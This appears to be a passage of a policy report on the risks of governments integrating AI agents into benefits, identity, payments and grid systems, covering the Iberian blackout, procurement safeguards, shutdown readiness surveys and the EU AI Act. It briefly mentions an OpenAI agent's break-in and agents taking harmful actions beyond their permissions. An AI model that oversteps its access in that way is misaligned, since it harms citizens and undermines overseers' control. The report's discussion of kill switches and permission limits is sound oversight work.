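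Automatic defences cut off customers, which is the usual response to a shortage of power, but this could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. Operators had to manually switch on the equipment that lowers voltage, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected just before the collapse. Earlier measures to calm swings in the grid had worked but also raised the voltage. This fits Perrow's warning that safety measures can interact with the rest of a system.

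The rest of the European grid was undisturbed, except for a small area of France near the border. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), used the French connection to restore power to its first substation ten minutes after the collapse and had met 99.95% of demand by seven the next morning. But the chair of ENTSO-E's board said that twice the interconnection capacity would neither have prevented the blackout nor sped up the recovery, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

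Spanish households spent 34% less than normal on the day of the blackout. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* estimates that they made up about half of this over the next two days, and that the blackout reduced GDP by less than €400 million. The government's preliminary upper estimate was €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). CaixaBank Research counted only household spending, so its estimate leaves out damage such as the broken industrial ovens that Reuters' *Post blackout in Spain and Portugal, companies count the cost* (2025) describes. Even so, the blackout in Spain and Portugal probably cost less than a faulty file on under 1% of Windows computers.

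Deaths are harder to measure. Officials reported eight, four of them linked to fires or to fumes from heaters and generators that people used in place of mains power. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected without the blackout, from the day it happened to two days after, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. It finds no clear increase in Portugal. An earlier Spanish estimate, in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), was 147, but its range included zero.

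Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in deaths over the whole week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Mild weather may also have limited the number of deaths.

AI did not cause the Iberian blackout or the CrowdStrike failure, and neither event threatened a government's control. Darius and colleagues suggest that a mistake in an AI-driven grid could bring a functioning society to a complete halt. The Iberian blackout is evidence that an outage of less than a day would not do this, but it doesn't show what would happen after two weeks, when hospitals might run out of generator fuel and shops out of food.

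### Whether deeper integration would remove these limits

Several things limited the damage in the two cases, and deeper AI integration could weaken each of them.

| What limited the damage | How deeper integration could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Crashed computers and dark streets were obvious at once | A model that makes wrong decisions may keep running for weeks |
| Over 99% of Windows machines did not crash | One model could serve most of the offices that matter |
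| The lines to France disconnected automatically | Offices may keep exchanging bad records unless someone builds a cut-off |
| Technicians and grid engineers could do repairs themselves | Staff may lose the skills, or the office may dismiss them |
| Households had cash and food for a day | A payment fault with a long backlog may outlast both |

None of these changes is inevitable. CrowdStrike now releases this type of update in stages and lets customers choose when to install it, so they are better protected than they were, even though they are more closely connected to their supplier than most customers are. A government could require the same for updates to a shared model. In the Spanish case, the danger in that part of the grid came from too little automation. The operators' manual switching was too slow, and automatic voltage control might have prevented the collapse.

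Integration is therefore most dangerous when it removes a boundary or a fallback without replacing it. The grid links helped Spain because they could disconnect in seconds and reconnect within minutes. A shared identity register with no way to isolate a faulty office would spread the fault to the other offices and then do little to help them recover.

### AI as a normal technology

Governments also have more time to protect themselves if they adopt AI slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that they will. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to do so. Better models can appear every few months, but organisations need time to turn them into useful products, change how people work and satisfy regulators. Factory owners took decades to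 get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, and they expect people to keep control of the most important decisions. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks it can't predict. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because this would create single points of failure. If they are right, most governments will still have staff and manual procedures when the first serious faults appear, and the hypothetical crisis would probably end at its second or third step.

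The strongest evidence against a long delay is what governments and companies had done by 2026. The American military was using Claude in a war within about two years of adopting it, although adoption should have been slow in this kind of work. The Emirati government has given itself two years to bring agentic AI into half of its operations. The comparison with electric motors may also overstate the delay, because an office can add an AI agent to its existing software without needing a new building.

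Competition can speed up adoption. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may recognise a risk and still go ahead because it expects its rivals to do so. They accept that institutions adapt, but argue that past adaptation doesn't show that the next safeguards will arrive in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition can reward safety, as with self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records fell behind more careful ones. This is only a partial answer, because everyone can see a car crash, while a shared model might run for five years before its first serious failure. By then the careful supplier may have lost the contract to a cheaper one. Their stronger answer is that announcements and licences are poor measures of how deeply an organisation depends on AI. Among the American government's AI uses whose stage was known, most had not moved beyond a pilot.

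Both sides can find support in the same evidence, because adoption is slow on average but can be very fast in particular offices. Those offices matter more to a state's stability than the average does. A country could keep clerks in 95% of its agencies and still be in trouble if the other 5% included payments, identity and emergency calls.

### Misread outages and hasty decisions between states

In the hypothetical crisis, a rival takes advantage of an accident. A government could also mistake its own accident for an attack and retaliate against a state that had done nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that military errors can look deliberate, and that some kinds of automation leave less time for checking and political judgement. They cite work by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on how AI could affect stability between nuclear powers.

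This danger is older than modern AI. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five.

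A separate source of evidence and a few minutes to think prevented a worse outcome in both cases. Integration could remove either. If one model interprets both the satellite images and the radar signals, they are no longer separate sources of evidence.

Outages create a similar problem, because the conclusion depends on what officials already expect. Suppose several public services fail together in 90% of serious cyberattacks and in 30% of accidental outages. In a calm year, when attacks cause 5% of major outages, the chance that such a failure is an attack is

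(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

During a border dispute, officials might reasonably raise that 5% to 30%. The chance of an attack then becomes 56%. The inputs are invented, but they show how a ministry could go from thinking the outage was probably an accident to thinking it was probably an attack without learning anything new about it.

Integration should change this calculation. If faults in shared models also make several services fail together, say in 60% of accidental outages instead of 30%, the chance that such a failure during the dispute is an attack falls from 56% to 39%. Officials who trained when services failed one at a time might not make that adjustment.

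The Iberian blackout shows how long a reliable answer can take. Invented reports blamed Russia on the first day. Investigators published their factual findings, which gave no sign of a cyberattack, in October, more than five months later. Spain had no reason to retaliate before then, but a government with hostile troops on its border might feel that it had only hours to decide whether to.

That fear can also push governments to automate faster. If one state's systems can recommend a response in five minutes, its rival may worry that its own committee, which needs an hour, will always be too late. Each state may then give its machines more authority than it would like, leaving both with less time to discover a false alarm. The pressure is weaker if hasty automation makes a state's own forces less reliable, because a general gains little from a fast system that attacks the wrong target. The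 incentive to race therefore depends on whether leaders notice these faults before a crisis.

No state is known to have attacked another because it misread an AI failure. The historical false alarms show that the mechanism is real, but people caught those errors in time.

### Why widespread failure need not be permanent

Even if every barrier failed, the state could still recover. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it becomes permanent. Their paper concerns civilisation as a whole, but the same distinction applies to a single country. If the five-step crisis has a 3.9% chance, and a state that suffers it has a 95% chance of eventually regaining its essential functions, the chance of permanent collapse by this route is 0.039 × 0.05, or about 0.2%. The 95% is another invented figure, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one.

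A long failure may not be permanent either. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, and the country did not have a permanent, internationally recognised one again until 2012. In the meantime, traders, clans and telephone companies provided some services, but people suffered terribly. The new government remained weak, but anyone who called the collapse irreversible in 2001 would have been wrong.

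A collapse would be permanent only if nobody could rebuild, either because people had lost the necessary skills, records and equipment or because a group in control could stop every attempt. Automation could contribute to both conditions, but an outage does not show that either has been met. Citizens could also permanently lose their influence without an outage, so a low chance of permanent collapse after a crisis does not mean that gradual disempowerment is unlikely.

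Recovery rates can mislead a government about its own preparations. Suppose a country would have ten serious crises in a century and recover from nine. If better fallbacks prevent five of those nine, the country has five crises and recovers from four. Its recovery rate drops from 90% to 80%, even though it has half as many crises and no more permanent losses.

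## Safeguards, laws and international agreements

A government can limit these dangers most easily before it signs a contract, while it can still choose what to connect and whom to depend on. The table lists seven safeguards and the channel each mainly addresses.

| Safeguard | Channel | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between services | Cascades | Slower checks and out-of-date copies of records |
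| Limited permissions for agents | Hostile takeover | More logins to manage and more requests for approval |
| Different underlying models | Common-mode failure | A second licence, and two models to repair |
| Tested fallbacks | Slow recovery | Trained staff, and disruption during tests |
| Exit plan | Supplier leverage | Portable records and regular trial moves |
| Independent appeal | Political crisis after wrong decisions | Reviewers, and a longer wait for a final answer |
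| Divided control | Seizure of power by a small group | Slower changes and occasional deadlock |

None of the seven measures does much about citizens' declining influence, which depends more on wages, taxes and votes than on how a government buys software.

For critical infrastructure, Thapa and colleagues define a pattern called "bounded deployment", which combines several of these measures. The operator limits what the AI may do, what it can reach and how much damage a mistake can cause, and keeps a way to undo its actions. They conclude that the most effective defences rarely involve the model alone.

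### One procurement decision

Suppose the imaginary benefits office decides 10,000 claims a day. A supplier offers AI agents for benefits, tax, identity and payments at €20 million a year, while four separate systems would cost €30 million. These figures are invented.

The office first decides which links it needs. The benefits agent needs an applicant's income but not her whole tax file. The payment system could run for a week on its last confirmed list of claimants, although a claimant whose income changed on Monday may then get the wrong amount on Friday. Local copies of records and a way to cut off each feed cost €1 million a year.

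The agent that approves claims should not also be able to pay them. If payments normally total €5 million a day, the payment system could stop at €6 million until an official investigates. That would limit an intruder to €1 million a day in extra payments. It would not stop an intruder who redirected the ordinary €5 million, so changes to bank details need a separate check. After a flood, the same limit could delay money that people urgently need.

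The supplier's model gets 2% of claims wrong, or 200 a day. A second company's model, which costs €2 million to license, has the same error rate, and half its mistakes are the same ones. If both models check every claim, they disagree on 200 a day, and the first model is wrong in 100 of those. About 14 caseworkers could settle the disagreements, spending half an hour on each. The first model's other 100 mistakes go undetected because the second model makes them too.

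The office also has to choose which decisions need a person's approval. 71 caseworkers could look at all 10,000 claims for three minutes each, which is barely enough time to open the file. Or they could spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 claims that the agents propose to refuse. The office chooses the refusals, because a claimant who is wrongly refused can lose her home.

These 85 caseworkers are also the fallback. Each can decide 50 ordinary claims a day by hand, so together they could decide 4,250, or about 43% of the usual number. They stay in practice because they read files every day. An emergency rule that repeats last month's payment would cover existing claimants, though it would overpay some of them. The office tests both arrangements by switching the agents off for one morning every three months.

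For the exit plan, the contract requires the supplier to hand over records, rules and test cases in a form a rival can use. The second company's model also decides all the claims for one day a year, which costs €1 million. Such a plan is easier to negotiate before a contract grows very large. In July, the US Department of Veterans Affairs gave Salesforce a contract worth up to $1.6 billion to build AI into existing work, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026).

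EU law makes it somewhat easier to leave a supplier. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move and, from January 2027, bans switching charges. However, the ban does not cover services that a provider has largely custom-built for one customer, as an integrated government system might be.

If a tenth of the refused claimants appeal and each case takes two hours, an independent tribunal needs about 29 reviewers. They should read the original documents instead of the model's summaries. Any change to the rules for refusing claims should require a second signature from a body that the benefits minister does not appoint, so that the minister does not control the rules alone. This requirement costs little but delays urgent changes, and it protects nobody if one party appoints both the minister and the body.

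At €50,000 a person, all of this costs about €9.7 million a year, nearly the €10 million that the integrated system was supposed to save. But four separate systems would also need a tribunal and people to review refusals. Without those two items, the extra cost is €4.7 million, so the integrated system is still €5.3 million cheaper. A smaller discount or a higher error rate could make the integrated system more expensive, and a ministry would miss this if it compared only the licence prices.

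### Where the safeguards conflict

A second model makes the system harder to maintain. If parliament changes the income limit for a benefit, the office has to update and test both models. Until it finishes, the models will disagree about many claims for reasons other than error. The extra work is easier to justify for identity and payments, where a joint failure would stop everything else, than for a chatbot that explains the rules.

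Cautious updating delays security fixes. If the office tries each update on a few claims for two weeks, it will catch some faulty updates, but known weaknesses will stay open during that time. Suppliers could reduce this delay by separating security fixes from changes to how the model decides. That works for the software around a model, but is harder when the weakness is in the model itself, as with prompt injection.

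Human approval slows AI systems down, and American officials disagree about how much of it is practical. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an IT official at the Department of Agriculture who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the department, wants AI tools to do the work and report back, under continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection disagreed at the same event, the article reports, and said a human always has to be in the loop.

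The two officials agree on more than this suggests. Rojas also said that an agent should not inherit the access rights of the employee who uses it, a limit that reduces the harm it can do unsupervised. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet, a security company that sells such controls, said they should be outside the model because "you can't expect the model to protect itself".

The FedScoop opinion article *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* proposes a compromise with three levels of permission. At the first level, an AI adviser may read information and make suggestions. At the second, a bounded agent may take reversible actions in a restricted setting, with short-lived logins. At the third, an agent may alter important records or make decisions with legal consequences, but it would first need independent testing and a rehearsed response to incidents. Each purchase would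 include a statement of everything the agent can access and do without approval.

This would give the benefits office a clear document to sign. The difficulty is deciding what counts as reversible, because an official can reverse a refused claim in a minute but cannot undo the eviction that followed it.

### How prepared agencies are

According to a widely repeated finding, fewer than a third of American federal agencies have a documented procedure for shutting down their AI agents. The business news site PYMNTS reports it as a share of agencies. The original source is a two-page white paper dated March 2026, Market Connections' *From Adoption to Accountability*, which gives the figure as 29%.

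Market Connections surveyed more than 200 government technology executives, according to GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026). The 29% is therefore a share of executives, several of whom may work for the same agency. Even if they were a random sample of 200, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way. Only 15% said their agencies had fully or partly implemented agents, so some agencies without a shutdown procedure may have had no agents to shut down.

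The survey's sponsor, ServiceNow, sells the kind of "control tower" software that the paper recommends. Market Connections belongs to GovExec, which reported the results and disclosed the relationship. These ties don't make the figure wrong, but it is weak evidence of how many agencies could stop an agent.

Some 84% of the executives reported documented rules for escalating a problem, but only 8% reported a defined framework for responding to incidents. These figures are hard to reconcile, though an agency might have rules on whom to call without having decided what that person should do. Only 6% reported a framework for overseeing outside suppliers.

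Two more industry surveys found similar gaps. In MeriTalk's *Agentic AI Is Moving Into Federal Workflows, but Readiness Gaps Remain*, 94% of 100 federal IT decision-makers said their organisations were prepared on security and oversight, but only 35% had defined when a person must review AI agents' work. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* describes a survey of 105 officials, conducted for a large government contractor. Of the officials, 58% said their agencies were using or piloting agents, and 28% were highly confident that they could do so securely.

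The three surveys had small samples and different questions, so their percentages cannot show a trend. In all three, however, officials reported confidence or activity more often than written procedures.

Many governments also lack a good list of the AI they use, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). A finance ministry without such a list might not know that its benefits office and its tax authority rely on the same model.

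### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the broadest binding law on these systems. It applies to companies that provide AI in the EU and organisations that use it, including public authorities, but not to AI used only for defence or national security. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, keep logs and design the systems so that a person can oversee and stop them.

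Most of those rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and critical infrastructure. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up supervisory authorities.

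*The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) says the new dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another extension if the standards are late again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly bought time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while someone worried about integration might object that it leaves too many systems out.

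Even after the postponed deadline, a supplier can keep selling a system without meeting the new requirements if it lawfully sold at least one copy of the same design before then. An electricity company could therefore install an unchanged 2027 system in 2030. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Suppliers change AI systems often, so the exemption may matter less than it seems, but it could also discourage them from making improvements. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate final deadline, which the 2024 Act set at August 2030.

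The benefits office shows how unevenly the Act covers linked public services. The table assumes that each function uses its own system.

| Function | Likely treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Deciding who gets a benefit, or reclaiming it | High-risk |
| Confirming identity from a face or fingerprint | Outside the high-risk biometric category |
| Ordinary tax administration | Not high-risk law enforcement |
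| Paying approved claims | Not a listed use |

The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced by Springlex (2024), includes an exemption for confirming identity. If one system handled all four functions, the rules for benefits would probably apply to it. But if four separate systems exchange data, a fault in a lightly regulated one can still stop someone's benefits.

Breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined, so in some countries the supplier could be fined for a breach while the ministry that used the system is exempt.

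For critical infrastructure, the Act covers AI only where it is a "safety component" in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. Safety components include systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*.

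The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to draft guidelines, shows how narrow the high-risk category is. It classes a system that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic as high-risk, but not a supervised system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid. The Commission accepts that a failure of the forecasting system could affect the grid's stability and the power supply, but does not consider the link between the forecast and the harm direct enough.

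Some of the distinctions are hard to apply. Software that detects anomalies in grid data counts as high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdowns, but not if it only gives a human operator something to check. In Thapa and colleagues' scenario, an AI assistant recommends a dangerous switching action and a tired operator accepts it. That assistant could be classified either way.

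The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that a supplier intends only for efficiency, automation or user assistance no longer counts as having a "safety function". It can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, so a supplier cannot escape the rules just by calling its product an efficiency tool.

### The Act's duties for general-purpose models

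The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. These rules already apply, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

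These duties on "systemic risk" mostly do not cover the failure of many offices at once, such as when a model used in 20 ministries misreads payslips. The voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance specifies four other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Hacker and colleagues trace this to the Act's definition, which requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. On the reading they consider most likely, a danger does not count, however great, if it is about as great in older models. They add that a model could stop counting as one of the most advanced when better ones appear, even though the same offices still depend on it.

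They would separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which companies to regulate. Legislators could still exempt small companies from some duties, but would no longer imply that small models are harmless. The EU's Digital Services Act already works somewhat like this. Its systemic-risk duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not their technology is advanced.

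Supervision may also be split between regulators. If one company builds both a model and the benefits agent that runs on it, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the company, while a national authority supervises the benefits office. After a failure, each regulator would have only part of the evidence until the two shared what they had.

### Supervision of suppliers to finance

Financial regulators go further in supervising shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to have exit plans for suppliers that support important functions. Regulators use the registers to identify suppliers that too much of the sector depends on.

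In November 2025 European regulators named 19 critical suppliers to financial firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. The regulators can inspect these suppliers and fine them for withholding information, but can only recommend changes to how they manage risks. If a supplier refuses, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service, which could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

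Similar British rules for "critical third parties" took effect in January 2025, but they bind only suppliers that the Treasury has designated. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any. Regulators can demand information and tests from a designated supplier, censure it publicly and limit what it provides to financial firms.

Both regimes protect the financial system. They could make a cloud company more reliable for everyone, but neither requires regulators to ask what would happen to pensions or tax collection if the company failed.

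### Guidance on AI in industrial control systems

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia, Germany and Britain, published joint principles for using AI in the systems that run power stations, water plants and factories. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks, use AI only where it has a clear advantage, test it, and keep people responsible for safety. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions.

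The agencies also recommend sending data out of a control system to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back into that system. In the electricity-grid scenario, this would have helped only if the tired operator had rejected the bad recommendation, because a person can still enter it into the system. The guidance also warns that staff may lose manual skills.

The principles are not binding, although a regulator or customer could write them into a contract. They address each operator separately, so 30 wind farms could all follow them and still buy the same vulnerable assistant. Testing is also difficult. Thapa and colleagues note that research on AI security often assumes transparent models and controlled tests, while infrastructure operators have old equipment, supplier systems they cannot inspect, and few chances to stop operations for a test.

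### Do rules for single models miss combined risks?

The AI Act largely fails to cover the risks that arise when several agencies rely on the same model. Suppose four agencies buy one model, and each follows the instructions for use, keeps logs and trains its staff. The supplier tests the model for the risks in the code of practice. All five have met the Act's requirements, but none has had to work out what would happen if the model failed in all four agencies at once.

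The Act has some tools for noticing such dependence. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk partly because of its reach, and one test of reach is whether the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Public authorities will also have to register many of their high-risk systems in an EU database, so an official could search it for suppliers that appear too often. But four agencies are far fewer than 10,000 users, and nobody is required to do that search.

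Rules written for AI do not address how institutions depend on each other or on shared suppliers, but some other laws do. A 2022 EU directive on critical entities requires governments to assess how sectors such as energy, health and public administration depend on each other. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the EU's financial sector, regulators count how many institutions rely on a technology supplier. Governments could adapt this approach to their own AI suppliers, but they would need a register of which offices use which models, and someone with the authority to act on it.

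The United States relies more on instructions to agencies. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it, offer people a way to appeal and stop using systems that do not meet the requirements. Agency officials can waive these rules. The rules apply to each use separately, so 445 high-impact uses could each pass even if many shared one supplier.

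### International bodies and channels

The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, part of the OECD's network of senior digital government officials, brings together officials from different countries to work out how to govern with agents in practice. In its September 2026 post, *Governing with agentic AI*, the group said that a shared challenge had brought its members together "more than any formal mandate". It cannot compel governments to act. Its most useful contribution might be a common way to record agents' permissions and failures, since national figures are so hard to compare.

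The United States and China have an urgent reason to talk about AI, because either could mistake an AI accident for an attack. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". No publicly known incident has yet tested the channel.

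Such a channel works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even an official who answers may not have the facts. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about its agent's break-in. If a similar break-in happened between the two powers, the responsible company's government might learn of it after the government that had been attacked.

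An incident channel is voluntary, and a government may be reluctant to admit that it has lost control of a system or to reveal what the system was for. The government still has a strong incentive to use the channel if silence would make the other side suspect an attack. The most useful early step would be for both sides to agree on what they will report and how quickly, and then to practise with an invented incident.

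### Disputes over authority and liability

In the United Arab Emirates, the Cabinet decided to integrate federal services, but in many countries government services may become integrated without anyone deciding that they should. A tax authority might buy a model because it is good, the identity register might buy the same one because the tax authority is happy with it, and the benefits office might buy it because it gets a discount. Low prices can speed this up. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to American federal agencies for $1.

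A central office that reviews AI purchases could refuse a fourth because the first three had already created enough dependence. The objection is that it would be slow and might prefer a single large contract that is easier to manage. It would also gain considerable power over other agencies. A legislature has the best claim to approve links between essential functions, since these change how the state works, but it could not sensibly vote on every software update. One workable division would let agencies buy ordinary tools but require a public vote before a system can both share personal records across departments and act on them without approval.

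Deciding who may switch a system off is just as difficult. The AI Act requires that high-risk systems can be stopped, but a caseworker who sees an error may not dare to stop payments to a million people. A senior official would have the authority but might not hear of the error until two days later. The supplier may be the first to know of a fault, but a government can object strongly if it thinks a supplier might decide when a system works, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

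The choice becomes easier if people can stop parts of the system. In the benefits office, any senior caseworker could halt new refusals, because the worst result would be a few days of overpayment. Stopping payments would need two people and a working fallback. Restarting refusals or payments should also need two people, since a tired official may assume that the fault has gone. A malicious caseworker acting alone could then waste some money but could not leave anyone without rent.

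Liability is unsettled in practice as well as in law. In the Booz Allen survey, 22% of officials said their organisations had not decided who was responsible when an agent caused an incident. In the Market Connections survey, 44% of executives reported contract clauses on the supplier's liability. A supplier will argue that the agency gave the agent too much access, and the agency will answer that the agent chose the wrong action. Amazon made the supplier's argument about its own engineer after the Kiro outage.

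A new EU directive on product liability, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured by defective AI will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone wrongly refused a state benefit would usually have to appeal or sue the state. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

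If the state had to pay the claimant first and then recover the money from the supplier, she would not need to find out whose software failed. Taxpayers would bear the cost if the supplier went bankrupt or its contract capped its liability, as software contracts usually do. A supplier with unlimited liability might charge much more or refuse to sell to governments.

People also disagree about whether some functions should be reserved for humans. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects on people, although national law can permit them with safeguards. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, but it shows that rivals can agree to reserve at least one function for humans.

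Excluding AI from ordinary services has a downside. PYMNTS reports that Virginia used agentic AI to scan regulatory documents and cut permit processing time by nearly 80%. Windpress' *Where should governments start with agentic AI?* summarises a World Economic Forum framework in which half of the government functions studied have high potential and manageable difficulty. The framework recommends caution about others, but its assessment is based on how ready they are for agents. People might still want a human to perform a function that is technically ready.

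The case for keeping people in charge of a decision is strongest where a mistake is irreversible, where somebody has to answer publicly for the decision, or where a refusal to obey could stop an abuse of power. Examples include removing a child from her parents, jailing someone and using force against protesters. But many of the human officials in the Dutch and Australian scandals carried out unfair policies for years. Reserving a decision for a person protects citizens only if that person has time to read the file, permission to say no, and no weekly quota of cases to close.
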